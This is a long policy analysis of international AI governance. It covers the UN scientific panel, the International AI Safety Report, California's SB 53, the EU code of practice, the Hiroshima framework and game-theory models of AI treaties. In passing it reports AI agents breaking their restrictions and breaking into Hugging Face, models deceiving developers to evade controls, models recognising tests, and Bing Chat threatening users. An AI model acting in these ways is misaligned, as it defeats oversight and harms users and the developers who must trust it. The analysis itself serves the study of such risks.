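Funding raises a similar problem, because the panel has named its four donors but not the amounts or terms. The resolution requires contributions to be public, which could mean disclosing only the donors' names or the full details. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling donations so that no donor pays for a particular report.

Funding for AI policy work often comes from the same few places. Tech Policy Press, which published Salvaggio's article and both of those by Tucker and his co-authors, has received money from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, whose fund is one of the panel's donors. Tech Policy Press disclosed this below the July article by Tucker and colleagues, who want the panel to do roughly the same.

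The dispute became more serious on 25 September, four days after the brief, when the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). The article reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel assesses. According to the newspaper, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

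A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to be biased but doesn't prove that they were. The brief didn't favor OpenAI, since it blamed poor cybersecurity and questioned how companies train their agents. But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson would say that talk of uncontrollable agents can also help AI companies by making their products seem more powerful. Readers can interpret the same brief as evidence for either view, so they need to know the members' interests and how the panel manages them.

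The UN does not seem to have introduced new disclosure rules by early December 2026. But the panel has answered one of the July criticisms, from Tucker and colleagues, who had asked whether its reports went through political filtering like the IPCC's summaries. According to the September press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". That assurance does not cover companies or donors.

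### Three ways to organise an assessment

The IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel all assess existing research and avoid recommending policies. The table compares how they do it.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A bureau that governments elect chooses the authors, mostly from nominations | Britain chose the chair, who appoints the writers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members from the Secretary-General's list |
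| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summaries | The chair, after comments from governments' advisers | The members, by broad consensus |
| Cycle | Six to seven years | About a year, with occasional updates | A year, with briefs when needed |
| Uncertainty | Fixed terms for confidence and probability | Describes disagreements in words | Lists evidence gaps; no fixed scale |
| Evidence | Mostly peer-reviewed studies | Research, including preprints, and company documents | Research, company disclosures and press reports |
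| Link to a negotiation | UN climate talks | AI summits, which produce nonbinding declarations | Global Dialogue, then a review of the Global Digital Compact |

The General Assembly voted to appoint the UN panel's 40 members, which gives the panel a stronger claim to represent the world than the AI safety report, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, chooses its writers. But those 40 people have to cover subjects ranging from computer chips to child psychology, while the last IPCC assessment had almost 20 times as many authors. On some subjects, the UN panel may have only one specialist, with no other member able to spot that person's mistakes. The panel can consult outsiders informally, but Bengio can add a specialist to the safety report's writing team without asking 193 governments.

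Suppose the evidence shows that AI companies' safety tests are unreliable. In an IPCC-style approval session, countries with large AI companies might weaken this to "some tests may have limitations", but they would then find it awkward to deny the weaker statement in later negotiations. The UN panel can publish the stronger sentence, but the same governments can dismiss it as the opinion of 40 scientists, because the vote to appoint those scientists did not commit governments to accepting their findings.

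The IPCC's long cycle allows for several rounds of review, but a government that loses an argument over one sentence may have to wait seven years for another chance. The UN panel reports every year, so each dispute matters less, and the panel can correct a mistake or add a missing subject the following year. However, its members have much less time to find mistakes before a report is published.

The UN panel warned in July that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Readers cannot tell whether "may" means a chance of 1% or 50%. A precise probability would be misleading for something that has never happened, but the IPCC also rates its confidence in findings without giving a probability. The UN panel could likewise express high confidence that OpenAI's agents broke their restrictions and low confidence about what future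 agents will do. Tucker and colleagues recommended this kind of language, though the members would need time to learn to use it consistently.

Both AI assessments depend more on companies than the IPCC does. AI researchers usually need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model or the records of an internal test, while climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission. Solving this would require governments to give independent researchers a right of access, so neither AI assessment can do it by changing its own procedures.

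The IPCC's connection to the climate talks makes its findings useful to negotiators, but it also gives governments a reason to fight over the wording and timing. The UN panel has largely avoided such fights because delegates at the Global Dialogue do not negotiate rules, which also means they have no text in which to put its findings.

That will change slightly in 2027, when governments will have to agree on some wording after receiving the panel's next report. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will not be binding, but they will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

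The Assembly can also use that review to decide whether the panel and the Global Dialogue should continue. Although governments cannot remove a finding from the panel's reports, they can decline to renew the panel, and its members will be writing their next report for the governments about to make that decision.

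## How evidence reaches declarations, standards and laws

When governments draft their common understandings in 2027, supporters of the UN scientific panel will look for its findings in the text, but finding them there won't prove that the panel influenced it. A law may cover biological weapons because a scientific assessment warned about them, or because legislators had already worried about them for years.

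### Five degrees of influence

A database or report can influence governments and companies to five different degrees, and each needs its own kind of proof.

| Degree | What happens | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A text names the resource | The name is in the text |
| Terms | Drafters adopt its definitions or categories | Distinctive words that match, and that nobody used earlier |
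| Agenda | It gets a subject onto the agenda | Organisers added the subject afterwards and gave the resource as a reason |
| Wording | It shapes what a rule requires | A draft that changed after the resource appeared, or drafters who explain that they relied on it |
| Conduct | States or companies behave differently | A change that similar states or companies did not make without the resource or rule |

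A resource need not pass through these degrees in order. Drafters can borrow a definition without citing its source, and diplomats can cite a report they do not intend to follow. The IPCC's range for emission cuts swayed a Dutch court even though diplomats had left it out of their decision.

A report written after a law cannot have influenced it, but an earlier date does not prove influence, even when the two texts are similar. Both may have drawn on an older text, the same people may have worked on both, or both may have responded to the same event.

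### The New Delhi Declaration

The second International AI Safety Report came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not mention it or any other scientific assessment. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use "risk" or "safety".

The declaration reflects little of the safety report. Bengio and colleagues covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but the governments wrote only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The declaration covers training and reskilling but not the possible job losses discussed in the report. The governments also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" without mentioning the weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues had found in companies' safeguards.

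The declaration's main subjects are affordable access to AI, economic growth, skills, science and energy efficiency. Bengio's team had narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition, so the report contained less on the subjects the hosts cared about most.

The declaration may never have included the report's findings, even in draft. A draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version, so nobody removed a warning in the last week. That draft had already been revised, though, so someone could have removed warnings earlier. Either way, governments cannot claim ignorance, because the first full safety report had been out for a year and their own advisers had commented on drafts of the second.

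The way the summits work probably explains much of this. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue that informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat limit the summits' long-term influence on policy. Bengio is a co-author, so this is partly the view of someone whose report the summit ignored. Because the host changes each time, no official has the job of carrying an assessment's findings from one declaration to the next.

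The declaration won very broad support. The summit's list of endorsers has 87 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 endorsers. The United States and the United Kingdom had both refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. A text that left out risks was probably easier for the United States to accept, since it had just declined to back the safety report. This doesn't explain why Britain signed, because it had complained that the Paris text did too little on national security.

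The governments also welcomed two new shared resources. The Trusted AI Commons will collect technical tools, benchmarks and good practices, and the Global AI Impact Commons will collect successful uses of AI. Governments that could not agree to mention a risk still agreed on these collections, although they don't have to use what either one contains.

### The outcome of the first Global Dialogue

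The UN panel had a better chance of being heard in Geneva because the General Assembly had given it a place on the programme. In the closing session, Estonia's Rein Tammsaar recalled that the panel had asked governments not to wait for certainty. "We have heard them," he said, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which this table compares with the panel's main findings.

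| The panel's finding | In the four areas of convergence |
|---|---|
| Countries need the capacity to shape and govern AI, not just access to it | Taken up almost unchanged |
| AI is already harming children | Taken up, as a need to protect children throughout the AI life cycle |
| The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters | Softened to "persistent divides" between countries, with no names or figures |
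| Safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities | Softened to a need to weigh opportunities against risks |
| People lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems | Absent |
| By the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act | Absent |

Negotiators are most likely to reuse these four areas of the summary, because the co-chairs thought governments were starting to agree on them. The rest of the summary has room for findings that are missing from the four areas.

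The summary also softened the human rights findings. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, one message from the panel's work was that AI had so far caused more human rights violations than benefits. The summary's wording was that human rights "must be considered", and even this milder version may overstate the agreement among governments. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the G77's statement. Japan's and Türkiye's statements did not mention human rights either, while those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay did.

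Some of the summary's wording predates the panel. The first area of convergence refers to AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". The same six adjectives appear in the same order in resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted before the panel had any members. The panel did not set the agenda in Geneva, since organisers also took the meeting's four themes from the resolution, according to the United Nations page on the meeting.

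One of those themes combined "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" with making national approaches interoperable, or able to work together. The four areas of convergence include interoperability, but none is devoted to safety. IISD lists the four priorities in Guterres's speech as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Of these, only capacity is prominent in the four areas.

The two findings that survived best already had support from governments. Governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, months before the panel reported. On children, Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders had called in June for AI systems suited to the user's age and for coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The panel provided better evidence for these concerns, but governments would probably have included them anyway.

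The second Global Dialogue will be a fairer test of whether the panel can influence an agenda, because its organisers can read the panel's work before they choose the themes. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to use the panel's findings as a guide. If they add a session on controlling AI agents and cite the panel's September brief, that would be good evidence of the panel's influence, whereas another session on capacity-building would not be evidence either way.

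It is harder to judge whether the panel's brief influenced calls for incident reporting. At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents. Both men spoke two days after the panel's brief, but also two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which Altman would have known about without the brief.

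### Where SB 53's categories came from

Tanner and colleagues summarise a dialogue in which participants discussed the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. According to their summary, these provisions cover four categories of risk and draw on the state's own expert report and the International AI Safety Report.

The link between California's SB 53 and the state's expert report is well documented. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was then a narrower bill, mainly about protecting whistleblowers and creating a public computing cluster. In July, within weeks of the report, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, added requirements for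 developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and announced that he was following the group's recommendations. The law's opening findings also name the group.

California's experts followed the International AI Safety Report in dividing risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are harms to society from widespread use, such as job losses. SB 53 does not use this division and does not cover job losses. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed kinds of model behaviour. Similar lists had appeared before the first international report.

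| Text | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Powerful offensive operations | Evading human control through deception |
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | Mass casualties from such weapons | At least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure | Autonomous conduct that would be a crime for a human, with similar damage |
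| Interim international report, May 2024 | Misuse of biology and other sciences | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Expert-level help with such weapons | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Evading its developer or user; unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft for a human |

The executive order came out days before the Bletchley summit, where governments first asked for an international report. California legislators could therefore have written nearly the same list without the report by Bengio's team. The list, the report and the order probably all reflect what a fairly small group of researchers and companies worried about in 2023.

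One of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53 looks newer than the others. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 had no close equivalent. Between the two bills, researchers published much more evidence of deceptive behaviour, and both expert reports discussed it. This category is the most likely to have come from shared evidence, although legislators could also have learned about the experiments from news coverage.

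Tanner and colleagues also report that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents. The two states did not adopt the OECD's definition unchanged. It covers events ranging from copyright violations to disasters, which suits a news monitor better than a statute aimed at a few developers, because a law requiring companies to report every such event would overwhelm regulators with paperwork.

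### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

All four risks that the code calls "systemic" are also in the International AI Safety Report, but the term has a different meaning there. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models. In the report, it is a risk that comes from widespread use, such as the loss of jobs. Under the report's categories, three of the code's four risks would count as malicious use and the other as a malfunction. The EU did not adopt the report's category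 of systemic risk, even though both documents use the term.

The act's wording more closely matches a different document. In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It warned of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The AI Act's explanation of systemic risk uses the same phrase and refers to "international approaches". The phrase is so awkward that two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. EU lawmakers evidently took it from a diplomatic text, months before the first international report existed.

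The report could still have influenced the code through the people who worked on both. Bengio chaired one of the four working groups that drafted the code. Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the first full safety report, was a vice-chair of that group. Rishi Bommasani, another of the report's writers, vice-chaired the transparency group and was also a lead writer of California's expert report. All three surely brought what they had learned from one project to the next. But they would have known much of it without the safety report, so nobody can say how much the report added.

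The drafters also made choices that did not come from any assessment. Their first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research among its main systemic risks, but neither is among the final four. A lack of evidence does not explain why they dropped discrimination, because the 2025 safety report had covered bias.

Laws can also influence shared resources. In 2021, the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act defined a serious incident partly as a disruption of "the management and operation of critical infrastructure". Three years later, the OECD used almost the same phrase in its definition of an AI incident. A country that adopts the OECD's definition is therefore also adopting some of the EU's wording, perhaps without realising it.

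### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the Hiroshima code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it in February 2025.

Companies answer questions based on the 11 actions in the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct, including how they assess risks, report incidents and share information. The OECD publishes the answers online, where anyone can compare them. But CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. A company can therefore give a flattering account of its safety work, and readers have to decide whether to believe it.

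The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the American policy group CAIDP, still counted 25 organisations in May 2026, so the framework seems to have attracted almost no new participants in a year. Ten large companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had promised in advance to take part. Four of the ten were Japanese, which fits the project's origins under Japan's G7 presidency.

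In May 2026, the OECD (2026) announced a shorter version of the framework that smaller companies could complete more easily. It has a better interface and fits with several other risk management systems, so companies can reuse existing work. Speakers at the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the new version also uses more data sources and that efforts are under way to get companies to adopt the OECD's incident categories. If they do, the framework will help spread shared terms even where no law requires them. The OECD (2026) demonstrated the new version at a ministerial meeting on 2 June and asked for reports by 1 September, in time for its next analysis.

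Two weeks after that demonstration, G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts. Neither the G7 nor the OECD seems to have explained why.

The simplest explanation for the omission is that the leaders had nothing to decide about the framework. Their digital ministers had dealt with the update in May, while the leaders concentrated on child safety, supply chains and AI infrastructure. France had also invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch, which drew more attention than the framework's questionnaire. Alternatively, at least one government may not have wanted to endorse the process, which would have been enough to keep it out because G7 texts need everyone's agreement. There is no public evidence of such an objection. The omission is still a little odd because the leaders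 discussed sharing information about incidents, which the framework covers. It suggests that the framework was a low priority, not that the G7 had abandoned it.

### Are the report's categories in Chinese law?

Participants in the same dialogue said that the safety report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and are prompting work to track risks. The meeting's rules prohibit revealing who said this, and the published summary does not name a law.

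China's main binding rules on generative AI do not fit the claim. They took effect in August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and focus on illegal content, discrimination, intellectual property and personal rights. A supporting technical standard lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for monitoring and assessing AI risks but does not sort them into categories. The participants may have had a newer rule in mind.

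A closer match is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the Chinese standards committee whose work is also in the MIT repository. This is guidance, not law. The first version, in September 2024, had two main groups, risks in the technology itself and risks in its use. The second version, a year later, has three:

- risks inherent in the technology, which roughly correspond to malfunctions
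- risks from applying it, which include much of what the safety report calls misuse
- risks that follow indirectly from its use, such as effects on jobs, which resemble systemic risks

TC260 added the third group after the first full safety report came out in January 2025, so the report could have influenced it. But the groups match only approximately. TC260's 2024 version, for example, put the danger of AI escaping human control under ethics, while Bengio's team treats it as a malfunction. It is also fairly obvious to divide the risks of a technology, whether AI or cars, into faults, uses and wider effects.

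Chinese officials knew about the report, since China had nominated an adviser to it. A commented draft of the framework or an explanation from its drafters could show whether they used the report. Until either is available, the participants' claim is plausible for Chinese guidance but doubtful for Chinese law.

### How far each resource got

The table gives the highest degree of influence for which there is reasonable evidence.

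| Resource and text | Degree | What else could explain the similarity |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report and New Delhi Declaration | None | There is little similarity to explain |
| UN panel's report and Global Dialogue | Citation, in the closing speech | Governments already wanted capacity-building and child protection |
| California's expert report and SB 53 | Wording | SB 1047 had contained some of the same ideas |
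| International AI Safety Report and SB 53 | Indirect, through the state's report | The 2023 executive order and SB 1047 listed similar risks |
| International AI Safety Report and EU code | Possibly wording | The same people worked on both, and the AI Act already listed similar risks |
| International AI Safety Report and Chinese framework | Possibly terms | The three groups are an obvious way to sort risks |
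| Hiroshima code and EU AI Act | Wording | An unknown earlier source for the shared phrase |

California's report did best. A governor had asked for it, it recommended policies, and a legislator had a bill ready to amend. The international assessments had none of these advantages. The Hiroshima code also shaped a law, but it is a set of instructions that governments negotiated, not an assessment of evidence.

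No case in the table shows evidence changing conduct. The Hiroshima framework comes closest, because 25 organisations filled in a questionnaire, but some of them had already published similar information about their safety work. Meta's case shows how difficult it is to credit any one document with a company's actions. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks by the Paris summit. Meta published its plan in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit began and before SB 53 became law, yet it refused to sign the EU code that July. The Seoul deadline explains the timing of Meta's plan better than any of the assessments do.

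## Why shared evidence has not produced binding commitments

Two governments can agree that an AI system is dangerous and that both would be safer without it, yet still refuse to make binding commitments. To see why, suppose each would lose 4 units by showing restraint, such as delaying a powerful model, and 10 units in a disaster.

In a threshold case, the states avert the disaster only if both restrain themselves. Each loses 4 if both do and 10 if neither does. A state that restrains itself alone loses 14, with 4 from the restraint and 10 from the disaster. Each state does best by matching the other, so diplomats mainly have to convince each side that the other will keep its word.

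In the gradual case, disaster is certain if neither state shows restraint, and each state's restraint cuts the probability by 30 percentage points. If both show restraint, a 40% chance of disaster remains, so each expects to lose 4 from disaster and another 4 from its own restraint, for a total of 8. A state that holds out while its partner shows restraint faces a 70% chance of disaster but loses nothing from restraint, so it expects to lose only 7. Holding out is better whatever the partner does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore hold out and lose 10, though both would have preferred to lose 8.

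The race case is the threshold case with one change, which is that a lone holdout gains 7 from getting ahead of its partner.

| | Each state, if both restrain | Lone holdout | Lone restrainer | Each state, if neither restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold case | −4 | −10 | −14 | −10 |
| Gradual case | −8 | −7 | −11 | −10 |
| Race case | −4 | −3 | −14 | −10 |

Evidence can lead states to restrain in the gradual case in two ways. Scientists might discover that there is a threshold after all and locate it, so both states know they are in the threshold case. Or they might show that the disaster would be worse than anyone thought. A state's own restraint saves it 30% of the damage, which is more than the 4 it gives up by restraining if the damage exceeds 13.3 (4 ÷ 0.3). Each state would then restrain even if its partner did not.

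Evidence helps less in the race case. The holdout loses 10 in the disaster but gains 7 from its lead, for a net of −3, better than the −4 it would get from joint restraint. Agreement therefore fails even though both states know exactly where the threshold is. Proof that the damage would exceed 11 would restore the deal, but only if neither state then valued the lead more highly.

A treaty can also change the payoffs directly. If trade restrictions lower a lone holdout's payoff by 2, that payoff falls to −9 in the gradual case and −5 in the race case, so a state does better to show restraint if its partner does. The ozone treaty's trade measures worked roughly this way.

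### How precise the evidence has to be

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this logic in a game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05, but everyone in the group lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

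Ten groups played each of four versions. When the players knew that they needed 150 chips and how much they would lose if they fell short, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group failed, whether or not the players knew the size of the loss.

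The students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more chips each than the students who knew it, about 16 instead of 15. But most of them bought fewer than they had pledged, and their groups ended up with just under 80 chips on average. Among the students who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged.

The prices explain this. When the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the 5-cent payment brought the chip's value to 20 cents. An expensive chip cost €1, so buying it lost the player money, even though it was worth €2 to the group of ten. When the threshold was known, a player who left the group a few chips short would lose the whole €15. In such a case, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching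 catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

So it matters how far scientists have to narrow the range. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges with the same midpoint in an experiment with 500 students. An expensive chip cost its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent payment, so their theory predicted that cooperation could hold only if the range was narrower than about 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95).

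| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the 140–160 version, every group suffered it. Shrinking the range from 100 chips to 20 made the players more honest but saved nobody, while shrinking it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. Research can therefore improve for years without changing what governments do, and then matter a great deal. (The results for the first and last rows are the same as in 2012, so these are probably the same groups, and the second study is not wholly independent of the first.)

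A vague warning may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later review, reports that players cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

The game is a rough model of AI at best. Its players were identical, whereas the United States and China have far more computing power than any other country. The students knew the range and the odds, but nobody knows whether AI has a single danger threshold, or in what units to measure it. The game also had no prize for getting ahead of a rival, such as the 7 that the holdout gains in the race case. The students played for real only once and could not punish each other, while governments meet repeatedly and can retaliate, which should make cooperation easier for them.

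### What only the companies know

If AI does have dangerous thresholds, developers will probably see the first signs of them in their own tests. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on the decisions that had led to its behaviour, though other developers could have learned from one.

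Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording problems internally as well as from reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues would therefore require every developer to keep records of risks and precautions, and would let courts compare a company's records with its competitors', so that unusually thin records would make a company look careless.

A national government can require disclosure only from companies within its reach. The American and Chinese governments could learn most of what the leading developers know, while Kenya's could not. A government that learned of a dangerous capability would also have security reasons to keep it secret, especially from the rival whose restraint it wanted. So the two states best placed to locate a threshold may be unwilling to tell each other where it is.

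### Whether anyone could check

In the threshold case, suppose a state believes its partner will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint then has an average payoff of −14 + 10*p* and holding out has a payoff of −10, so the state should show restraint only if *p* is above 0.4. Inspections can help by raising *p*.

Regulators could check CFC limits with production and trade figures, but AI has no equivalent. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A limit on computing power also weakens as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy. Testing the model itself is also an incomplete solution, since Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests.

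Inspectors with enough access to rule out cheating might also be able to steal secrets, so governments and companies are likely to resist the inspections that would most reassure their rivals.

Poor inspections weaken penalties too. In the gradual case with a penalty of 2 for holding out, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 if inspectors catch only 40% of holdouts. A lone holdout then expects −7.8, slightly better than the −8 from joint restraint. The treaty holds only if inspectors catch more than half of holdouts.

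### Rivalry and the American objections

A treaty on frontier AI that left out the United States or China would miss much of what it was meant to control. Both have reason to think that a lead in AI would bring wealth and military power, so they are closer to the race case than to the threshold case. China, which is behind in computing power, could also see a freeze as making the American lead permanent.

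Evidence of danger can make binding commitments harder to reach. A finding that AI could shut down a country's power grid may lead one official to favor restraint and another to try to develop that capability first. The UN scientific panel cannot assess the military side of such findings because its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

American officials have been fairly clear about their objections. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to impose centralised control and global governance on AI. A year later, during the General Assembly's opening week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

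Trump seemed to take AI's risks more seriously that autumn, but he still opposed strong regulation. In September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) that he had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. In early November, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

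Someone can hold this position and still accept that AI has serious risks. They may think that national governments should manage those risks, that rules would slow useful work, and that a rival would cheat. The worry about cheating is reasonable while nobody can verify compliance. Research on how to inspect data centres might address that worry, but another report on the dangers of AI would not.

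China's government has been friendlier to UN work on AI, but so far that has mostly meant supporting bodies that cannot restrict what Chinese developers do. That support therefore reveals little about whether China would accept a binding limit.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Every government faces the evidence dilemma, even if it is not in a race. Suppose a minister fears that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. The minister can require safeguards now, but if the danger turns out to be small, companies and their customers will have paid for nothing. Or the minister can wait for proof, which might be an outbreak. There is a case for acting early, since a parliament can repeal a bad rule but cannot undo a pandemic. But a government that acted on weak evidence about every possible disaster would regulate a great deal for little benefit.

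Treaties make the timing harder because governments that wait for strong evidence before negotiating still have to agree on a text and ratify it. AI developers can easily release several generations of models in that time.

Casper and colleagues argue that demands for evidence can delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research, and the researchers draw a parallel with the AI debate. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also quote a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, the Californian AI bill that the governor later vetoed.

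People ask for more evidence when they want to stall, but also when there isn't much evidence, so the similarity between the quotations is not strong proof of stalling.

Their argument about bias is stronger. Researchers study what they can measure, so a law that follows the existing evidence will neglect harms that are difficult to measure. For example, it is fairly easy to stop a chatbot from insulting an ethnic group and much harder to detect subtler prejudice in how it describes people. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Much AI research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics who have taken their money.

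Defenders of evidence-based policy make several different arguments. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. For example, restricting a chatbot would prevent very little if a search engine gives a would-be attacker the same instructions.

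Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 colleagues took a more moderate view in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted strong evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for less committal ones on weaker evidence. They also proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. A government could therefore keep waiting for evidence it already had. Casper and colleagues add that the AI Risk Repository had arguably supplied the taxonomy already.

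They also complain that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Li, for instance, co-founded the AI company World Labs. The group should have disclosed these ties, but its argument that costlier rules need stronger evidence is sensible regardless of them.

Separating two kinds of rule resolves much of the disagreement. Casper and colleagues call a rule substantive if it limits what developers can do with AI, and a process rule if it limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

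The paper lists 15 such measures. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and five partly in place, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each had only one, a government AI institute.

The two sides have since moved closer in practice. Li and Bommasani both worked on the expert report behind California's SB 53, whose main requirements are the kind of process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted.

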